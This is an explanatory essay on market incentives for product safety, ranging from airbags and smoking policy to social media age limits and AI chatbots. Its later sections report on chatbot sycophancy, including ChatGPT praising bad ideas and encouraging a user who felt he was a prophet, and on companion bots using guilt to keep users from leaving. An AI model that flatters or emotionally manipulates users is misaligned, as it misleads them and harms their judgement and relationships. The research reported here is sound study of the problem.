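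The cost of airbags seems to have had little effect on car sales, though carmakers had feared it would put buyers off. Abeles and colleagues found that a model's annual sales rose by about 1,000 cars on average in the year an airbag became standard, while the average change across all models and years was a fall of about 2,250. They call this "suggestive, not definitive". Carmakers often add equipment when they redesign a car, and a new design attracts buyers by itself.

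### Whether protected drivers take more risks

A safety feature can do less good than engineers expect if people respond to it by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had cancelled out the benefit of the federal car safety rules of the 1960s. He thought drivers survived more crashes but drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering looked for this effect among 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996 (*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, 2006). They found that cautious drivers were the most likely to get airbags and anti-lock brakes, and that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips.

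This evidence is weak. The researchers did not observe how fast anyone drove, and their sample included only 16 crashes in which someone was visibly injured or worse. They estimated that airbags reduced the chance of such a crash by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, which they acknowledge in a footnote is large. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 70 percent reduction to a 30 percent increase.

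The used-car study's finding that driver's airbags saved lives is more informative. The study measured deaths per vehicle rather than per crash, so its estimate includes any extra deaths in those cars from careless driving. It does not cover pedestrians, but Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat-belt laws and found that higher belt use reduced deaths in cars without a significant increase in deaths among people outside them. In 1995 George Hoffer and two colleagues reported that injury claims rose after car models gained airbags, but Hoffer later questioned this finding because the data included rental cars.

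Maheshri and Winston are still right to criticize most crash research for relying on police reports, which omit the crashes that drivers avoided. A study of crashed cars can show that an airbag helps in a crash, but not whether people with airbags crash more often. Airbags may well make some people a little less careful, but this seems unlikely to cancel out most of the benefit, since few drivers think about their airbag when deciding how fast to go.

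### Deaths from early airbags

An airbag has to inflate before the person moves forward into it, so its surface can travel at around 150 mph, according to the traffic safety website Science Serving Society. Anyone too close can be badly hurt, even in a minor crash. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths from airbags up to the start of that year. The dead included 180 children, 28 of them in rear-facing child seats.

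The federal standard was partly responsible. Airbags had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, which required a powerful bag. In northern Europe, where most people wore belts, makers often used bags 30 to 50 percent smaller, and small studies of crashes there found none of the serious problems seen in America. American officials had known of the danger. In the 1984 rule, the government wrote that it could not be certain an airbag would never kill a child, and Ford had given that risk as one of its reasons for delaying passenger airbags.

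NHTSA allowed weaker airbags starting with the 1998 model year, and a public campaign told parents to put children in the back seat. Albaum reports that deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002.

Airbags have saved far more people than they have killed. NHTSA estimated that they had saved about 14,000 people by January 2004. But the early passenger airbags probably killed more children than they saved. Without a mandate, these deaths might still have happened, since carmakers were already fitting passenger airbags ahead of the legal deadline. Carmakers could, however, have chosen gentler airbags, and worried parents could have bought a car without a passenger airbag.

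### Why Americans smoke less

Americans smoked about 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963 and fewer than 700 in 2022, a fall of about 85 percent. Several overlapping causes contributed, so any estimate of their relative shares is rough, but economists have estimated the effect of each main policy separately.

Price has had the best-documented effect. Reviews of the research typically find that a 10 percent price increase reduces cigarette purchases by about 4 percent. After inflation, a pack cost roughly three times as much in 2022 as in 1963. At that sensitivity, the price increase alone would have reduced consumption by about 36 percent (3 to the power of −0.4 is 0.64). Taxes caused only part of the increase, since the 1998 settlement and the companies' own pricing also contributed.

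Taxes may also have less effect on the people who still smoke. Kevin Callison and Robert Kaestner studied recent state tax increases and estimated that the tax would have to double to reduce adult smoking by as much as 5 percent.

William Evans, Matthew Farrelly and Edward Montgomery found that workplace smoking bans reduced the share of workers who smoked by 5 percentage points and the daily number of cigarettes per remaining smoker by 10 percent. If a quarter of workers smoked beforehand, they would smoke 28 percent fewer cigarettes in total (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). About 60 percent of adults have a job, so bans in every workplace would reduce total consumption by about 17 percent. Many employers banned smoking before any law required it, so smoke-free laws can account for only part of this reduction.

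Smoke-free laws are also meant to protect nonsmokers, but Jérôme Adda and Francesca Cornaglia found that bans in American bars and restaurants led some smokers to smoke more at home, exposing their children to the smoke.

Advertising bans seem to have the smallest effect. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and estimated that a ban on all tobacco advertising reduces consumption by about 6 percent, while a partial ban does little because companies move their spending to whatever is still legal. The US ban of 1971 covered only television and radio, and may have helped the companies at first. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast free anti-smoking messages, and consumption per adult fell by about 7 percent in three years. The ban ended most of those messages along with the advertisements, and by 1973 consumption had risen by about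 4 percent.

The table combines these estimates. Its last column uses a logarithmic scale, on which successive percentage cuts add up.

| Cause | Estimated cut in cigarettes per adult | Share of the fall since 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Price tripling | 36% | 24% |
| Smoking bans in all workplaces | 17% | 10% |
| Ban on all advertising | 6% | 3% |
| Everything else | 69% | 63% |
| Total | 85% | 100% |

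This probably overstates the effect of advertising bans, since the United States never had a full one. "Everything else" includes help with quitting, e-cigarettes and changing social attitudes, but information about the harm was probably a large part of it. In the 1950s, American college graduates smoked about as much as everyone else. After the health evidence appeared, they quit much faster than people with less education, even though everyone faced the same taxes, which should have deterred poorer smokers more.

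David Cutler and Edward Glaeser found that Americans smoked less than Europeans, even though Europe had higher cigarette prices and stricter smoking rules. They attributed almost half of the difference to Americans being more likely to think that smoking was harmful.

Governments produced much of this information, most famously in the Surgeon General's 1964 report, though their limits on tar claims suppressed some of it. Laws and information also reinforced each other, since voters who had learned that smoking kills were more willing to tax it.

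In countries that adopted strong policies later, the policies may account for more of the fall in smoking. David Levy and colleagues modelled Brazil from 1989 to 2010 and estimated that its policies had cut the share of adults who smoked by 46 percent. They attributed almost half of that reduction to higher prices, 14 percent of it to smoke-free laws and another 14 percent to marketing restrictions. But their model takes the effect of each policy from earlier studies, so it does not independently test those effects.

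### Minimum ages for social media

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require social media companies to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The law covers platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies that do not take reasonable steps to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million (US$32 million), but children and parents face no penalties.

The companies removed or restricted about five million accounts, but this had much less effect than one would expect from that number. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and they could open new ones. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, followed 803 children in this age group and their parents. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4 percent before the law to 42.1 percent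 three months later, according to *Most Australian under-16s' social media accounts unaffected by ban, regulator says* (Sinha, 2026). More than eight in ten still used social media, most of them as often as before.

An earlier eSafety survey found a larger fall in the share of children with accounts, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). The two surveys presumably differed in whom they asked or how, and even the larger fall leaves nearly a third of children with an account. *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media* (Cornell, 2026) reports a result close to eSafety's for use rather than accounts.

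Children can use some platforms without an account, which helps explain why use fell less than account ownership. This may also have made supervision harder, because parents have no account to check when a child watches videos without logging in. Parents knew less about their children's social media use after the law than before it, according to FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026), so there was no sign that they had moved to chatbots instead.

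The strongest case for a minimum age is that it could help children who use social media only because everyone else does, as Bursztyn and colleagues found many American students did with TikTok. But a ban can do this only if most children leave. While eight in ten are still there, a child who obeys the law loses touch with friends, just as if she had quit alone. A ban that halved use might therefore do much more than twice as much good as one that cut it by a quarter. Three months is also a short time in which to judge the law, and children who turn 10 or 11 under it may never open accounts. eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and family members for two years.

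The regulator blamed the companies for failing to introduce effective age checks. In June 2026 the government said it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand evidence of what companies had done, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was about A$99 million every three hours. A company that expects today's 14-year-olds to use its service for decades might accept an occasional fine of that size, although repeated fines would be harder to ignore.

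Other governments moved to set age limits before the results were known. Denmark's government agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026. Malaysia announced a minimum age of 16. In the United States, Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal appeals court let the state enforce this law from November 2025 while a free-speech challenge continued.

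Limits on hours may be as hard to enforce as limits on age. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours when Meta's settlement blocks teenagers' access. Korean researchers found that the law lengthened children's sleep by only a minute or two a night. Some children used their parents' identity numbers, and others played on their phones, which the law largely exempted.

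Instagram has tried changing the default settings instead. In September 2024, less than a year after more than 40 states had sued Meta over harm to young users, it began moving under-18s into "teen accounts". These are private, limit who can message the user, silence notifications overnight and remind users to leave after an hour. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta said in April 2025 that 97 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept them. Hardly any teenagers had turned on the optional "Take a Break" reminder, so defaults make a large difference to how many teenagers use a safety feature. But the 97 percent leaves out children who gave a false age, and some teenagers may have kept the settings because they did not want to ask a parent.

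Even when users keep a safety setting, it may not work. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee quoted earlier, and a group of academic researchers and child-safety organizations published tests of 47 Instagram safety features. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and that only eight worked as described. Meta disputed the findings and said that teenagers with the new accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both could be partly right, because Béjar's team used test accounts and Meta described what happened to real users. Meta has not published enough data for outsiders to check its claims.

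## What chatbot users reward

Instagram's users had little say in the app's default settings. Chatbot users have more influence because companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers. Users' preferences therefore shape the product before anyone decides whether to pay for it or switch to a rival. Training on these reactions would make chatbots safer if people preferred answers that served their long-term interests, but it produces sycophancy if they prefer to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

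### How users' approval trains a model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described how it trains its models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers to many prompts. OpenAI scores these answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several measures, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

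The result depends on how much weight expert grades and users' approval each get. Suppose expert graders give a candid answer 0.8 and users give it 0.5, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 from the graders and 0.9 from users. If users' approval makes up 20 percent of the total score, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

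OpenAI learns what users like from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and by asking users which of two answers they prefer. ChatGPT users saw such pairs of answers millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

Training a model on these choices can turn a slight preference among users into a uniform habit. A common method gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(rB − rA)). If 55 percent of people prefer the flattering answer to the candid one, its score is about 0.2 higher. The model then learns to produce whatever scores higher. A car maker whose customers split 55 to 45 would probably sell two versions, but the model may end up flattering nearly everyone, including the 45 percent who preferred the candid answer, unless another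 part of the training counteracts this.

An early study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found in 2023 that agreeing with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Low reports that early versions trained heavily on users' choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

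*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose a ChatGPT update in spring 2025. Engineers made many versions, picked the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested them on a sample of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

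Users complained immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It also encouraged someone who said he felt like a god and a prophet. Fortune reported complaints that the flattery made ChatGPT ridiculous and unhelpful. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

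OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used to train the model. It said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the part of the score that kept sycophancy in check.

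OpenAI also admitted that its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users who tried it liked it.

This episode supports Zuckerberg's argument up to a point, since public complaints got rid of a bad product within days. But OpenAI withdrew it too soon to show whether users would have left, and the company's own tests had suggested that they would use ChatGPT more. The people who complained online may have had different tastes from the testers, or the flattery may have pleased people at first but soon become tiresome.

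The complaints led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery. It went back to its March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. That version remained the default for hundreds of millions of people without a similar outcry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse. Other users would not have noticed this kind of harm in their own conversations, so it gave most customers no reason to complain.

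### Advice that tells people they are right

The best experimental evidence on sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared the advice of 11 AI models with advice from people. On general questions, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 percent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

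They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their behaviour, or one that disapproved of it.

| Outcome, 800 people discussing their own conflict | Sycophantic chatbot compared with disapproving one |
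|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies had a larger effect on judgement in these experiments, making people 43 to 62 percent more convinced that they were right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

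Participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a human had written it, but the advice changed their judgement just as much.

For advice like this, the weight buyers give to a safety improvement, *a*, may be negative, since people preferred the chatbot that left them with worse judgement. Some of the harm is also to people other than the user, such as a friend who never gets an apology. He does not rate the chatbot's answer, so his interests do not affect its training.

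However, the experiments may overstate how much people dislike candour. In the live chats, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng et al., 2025 preprint). They had asked users for ambiguous disputes, so some users were probably in the right and had good reason to prefer the chatbot that agreed with them. A chatbot that tactfully explained the other person's side might have done better than either. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

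In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported a similar preference in experiments where 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political topics such as gun control. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and saw those chatbots as unbiased, but saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers can learn little from a single conversation about how a chatbot affects someone's life. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

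People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42 percent longer than people who typed. After adjustment for time spent, they were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the voice was one reason they spent longer, and the adjustment leaves out any harm from that extra time, so these results don't establish whether a design that increases use harms its users.

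People who used the chatbot most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than other participants who had started at the same level. The differences were small, and OpenAI cautions that they are correlations. The study did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. Average loneliness across all the groups fell very slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the change could have been seasonal.

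The trial also can't show whether people would have kept using a chatbot that made them lonelier. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so even those who disliked the chatbot had a reason to continue. If heavy use does make people lonelier, a company that treats heavy use as a sign of satisfaction may count some of the users it harms most among its most satisfied.

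### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". The company had recently acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media later compared the two models and judged GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

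Many of GPT-4o's admirers were furious, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from that August under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts are good evidence that some users felt strongly, but they came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so they don't show how common those feelings were.

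It is also unclear how much people were objecting to a safer model. Some complained that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for complex work, which are complaints unrelated to flattery. Others called it cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes that it was less empathetic. Some users believed that GPT-4o had helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to a Wall Street Journal report on the news site To Vima. If he is right, replacing the model may have put a few users at greater risk, even though it made most safer.

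OpenAI then tried to protect users without withdrawing the model. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen a different one. Users who had won back GPT-4o could no longer be sure they were talking to it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and describes how such switching became a further grievance.

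On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

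The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Low use of a hidden option is weak evidence that people don't want it, as with Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder.

Still, OpenAI had little revenue to lose. Fortune put the 0.1 percent at about 100,000 people. If all of them paid $20 a month and cancelled, the company would lose $24 million a year. The Wall Street Journal said the number could be in the hundreds of thousands, which would raise the loss severalfold. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed credit for its retirement. The legal cost the company avoided (L in the earlier model) may have influenced the decision more than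 users' willingness to pay.

### Whether a less flattering chatbot keeps its users

OpenAI's managers seem to have believed that they were losing users because of the safer model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with people, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could become friendlier again because the company had reduced the serious mental health risks.

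In December Altman went further, asking staff in a memo for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. Low reports that OpenAI had already changed its training to keep this feedback from having too much influence, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review. But Altman's memo suggests that competition was pushing OpenAI back towards training for users' immediate approval, even though the company knew the risk.

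The managers may have been wrong about why growth had slowed. Google had released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5 came out, and its Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT in the app store. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling to keep subscribers in April 2026. Anthropic had also been gaining business customers and programmers, who probably cared more about how well a model worked than how warmly it praised them.

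The most useful evidence would be a year-long experiment in which a company gave a random sample of users a less flattering model and counted how many still used it, or paid for it, at the end. OpenAI's explanations and the press investigations describe only short tests. They do not give the size of HH's lead in daily returns or say whether it would have lasted. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange, which is an even less direct measure of long-term use.

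Flattery could raise or lower chatbot use in the long run. Someone who opens a cafe on a chatbot's advice and loses his savings may stop trusting it. Flattery would then raise use at first and lower it later, as Facebook's extra notifications did. But a user who quarrels with his friends after bad advice may not blame the chatbot, and may talk to it more because he has fewer people to talk to.

Even a year of retention data would not show whether a model was good for people. To find out, a company would need to ask the same users about their lives and follow up with those who left.

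### Paying for a candid chatbot

Surveys of how much people would pay for candid AI are likely to overstate demand for it. Most people would presumably say they want an honest chatbot, but Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their views. Someone willing to pay an extra $5 a month for honesty might therefore spend it on the more flattering product.

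A better study would let people use two chatbots for several weeks, show some of them each chatbot's score on an independent sycophancy test, and then offer everyone a choice between the two at different prices. Comparing the two groups' choices would show how much of the problem was a lack of information. If people still paid for the more flattering chatbot after seeing the scores, better information would do little to help. The choice would have to involve real money, since surveys were a poor guide to how many people would buy airbags.

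Spending on GPT-4o provides a little evidence. After August 2025, some people apparently kept paying for a subscription partly to keep using GPT-4o, the model that experts considered less safe. But the same $20 a month also bought newer models and other features, so we cannot tell from the price how much they valued GPT-4o itself.

Some people may also pay for candour when mistakes have serious consequences. A programmer soon finds out if a chatbot has praised code that does not run, and a writer who wants to improve a manuscript gains nothing from empty compliments. The programmer can check the answer and the writer has a clear purpose for it, but someone asking whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister usually has neither advantage.

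### Switching over a company's conduct

Users have sometimes switched chatbots because they disapproved of the company. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by about 50% that day, and the app reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

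This is some of the clearest evidence that an AI company's principles can win it customers. It also shows that leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving Instagram, since a user's friends don't have to move too. But it is weak evidence that people choose safer products. Claude gave its users the same answers after the dispute as before, and the people Anthropic's restrictions protected were mostly not its customers. The new users were rewarding Anthropic's stance on harm to others, and perhaps punishing OpenAI for its stance.

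A jump in one day's downloads also doesn't show how many people stayed. Some may have installed Claude to make a point and kept using ChatGPT at work, and news coverage would have brought in others who had no opinion about the dispute. Those who switched didn't necessarily get more candid advice either, since a Claude model was among the 11 that Cheng and colleagues had tested for sycophancy.

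## Paying customers, ratings and insurers in the AI market

Most of the people who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 had presumably been using it free, so OpenAI lost little revenue when they left. Paying customers have more influence. According to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's roughly $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

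### How AI companies earn money

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20 percent below the company's expectations, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion annualised.

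The two companies are closer in size than these figures suggest, because they count revenue differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI's annualised revenue in September was about $70 billion by Anthropic's method.

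What matters for users is how the money depends on their behaviour. An AI company's monthly profit from one person is roughly

fee + (ad revenue per message − cost per message) × messages.

Suppose each message costs an AI company 1 cent to answer. The company keeps $15 from a subscriber who pays $20 and sends 500 messages, but only $10 if the subscriber sends 1,000. It does best if subscribers get what they came for quickly and then renew. If a free user sees ads that bring in 2 cents a message, the company earns $5 after costs from 500 messages and $10 from 1,000, so it gains from longer conversations, as a social media platform does.

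Even a company that sells no ads may watch usage closely, because it can't know in advance whether a subscriber will renew. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent and cared more about whether people came back. Daily return rates also favoured the flattering HH version. OpenAI now sells ads too, and a spokesperson told Forlini that this business is "scaling rapidly".

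Companion apps such as Replika charge for a relationship with a chatbot, mostly by subscription. A flat fee can reward companies for making users dependent, since a user who feels unable to give up the chatbot will renew. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps in 2025. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with something likely to keep the user there, such as an appeal to guilt. In their experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, but the pushier ones also made people more inclined to drop the app. A company that measured only the length of conversations would miss that added risk of losing customers.

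### What business customers ask for

Businesses that buy AI mostly want it to do the work correctly, keep their data secure and not get them sued. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter mainly because its models were weaker relative to its rivals', and also mentions problems with how long the company keeps customers' data. Since 2023, the large AI companies have promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output, which protects the buyer but not the person using the model.

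Some of these demands do help individual users. An accounting firm, for example, wants a model that flags when its answer about a tax rule may be wrong. If the AI company puts the same model in its consumer app, the app's users get some of the benefit. But the company can also train the consumer version separately to give warmer or more flattering answers.

A business customer also asks AI developers to address only the problems that concern it. An airline wants its chatbot to describe the refund policy correctly, because it may have to pay for a mistake, as Air Canada did in 2024. An employer has much less reason to mind if the office chatbot gives an employee bad advice about her marriage. The maker of a companion app, also a business customer, may want a model that people find hard to leave.

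### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out in theory how much safety paying customers would produce. One AI company, the provider, sells a model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies that use it to answer their customers. The model saves the agencies money but sometimes causes accidents that lead to fines or damage their reputation. For example, it might give a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation. More safety training makes accidents rarer.

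The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much further training to add using its own data, and finally competes with the other firms for customers. A firm's cost per sale is

base cost + b / sᵝ,

where s is the total safety training behind its chatbot, b is how much the firm loses from accidents, and β is how quickly training reduces them. If the provider does n units of training and the firm adds k, then s = k + nᵖ, with p between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training suits the firm's needs less well than its own data.

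Each firm keeps adding training until another unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Suppose every firm's target is therefore s = 10, and p is ½. If the provider does 36 units of training, they are worth 6 to each firm, and each firm adds 4. If the provider does 64, they are worth 8 and each firm adds 2, so the traveller gets the same level of safety.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that cuts its accident costs wins customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. With five firms, fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas put the firms' target about 53 percent above the profit-maximising level, but still about 3 percent below the level that is best when consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services are also counted.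 Competition can therefore make firms spend more on safety than they would jointly choose and still leave them spending too little. It can also lower the target, because adding more firms leaves each with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training.

The provider's training benefits every firm, but the provider earns only the share of the gain it wins in negotiations. If it gets half of that gain, charges a flat fee, and p is ½, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms also do some training of their own. The firms would all gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone and won't pay for a benefit to its competitors.

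In that example, travellers are no less safe because the firms make up the difference, but five firms each pay for work the provider could have done once. Users become less safe when the best level of provider training is higher than what any of the firms would reach on its own. This is more likely when many firms use the same model.

Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the firms for it. A minimum safety standard can raise investment, though a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or stop firms from using AI. Tsoy finds that if switching providers is costly, competition between them lowers their fees without changing how much anyone invests.

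The model has not been fitted to data, and it leaves out catastrophic risks and products sold directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. Its more important limitation for wellbeing is that the incentive to invest depends entirely on b. Firms invest because accidents cost them money. If users never trace their loneliness or bad decisions to a chatbot, b is close to zero, and neither the firms nor the provider has a reason to invest, however many competitors there are. For a companion app that profits from dependence, b could be negative.

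### Ratings and certificates

A rating could raise b by showing customers which products are harmful, as a crash-test award shifted some car sales. Several organisations already rate chatbots or their makers. Common Sense Media publishes risk ratings for parents, and in 2025 it judged companion apps an unacceptable risk for under-18s. HumaneBench, released that November, scores models on their replies in hundreds of situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, and none scored above a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition.

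It is much less clear whether any of this changes what people use. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten laws, standards, tests and labels for AI. They judged only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, strong at giving buyers a signal they can act on. They say it has documented value in procurement but give no figures, and they cite no measurement of a rating's effect on chatbot use. They found that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people who use it.

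One argument for certification applies Akerlof's argument about lemons to AI companies, which can't charge more for safety that buyers can't see. Publishing the details voluntarily may even hurt a company, because regulators, competitors and people who want to sue can use a list of its model's known weaknesses. A competitor that says little avoids this problem. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

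Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify deployed AI systems at several levels, the higher of which would require evidence that a system benefits its users. Their best precedent is SOC 2, an audit of how well a company protects its customers' data. No law required it, but large buyers began asking for it, and suppliers that wanted their contracts had to get it. The researchers concede that a certificate may achieve little if buyers care more about price and convenience, so they want certification to count in procurement rules and in the decisions of investors and insurers.

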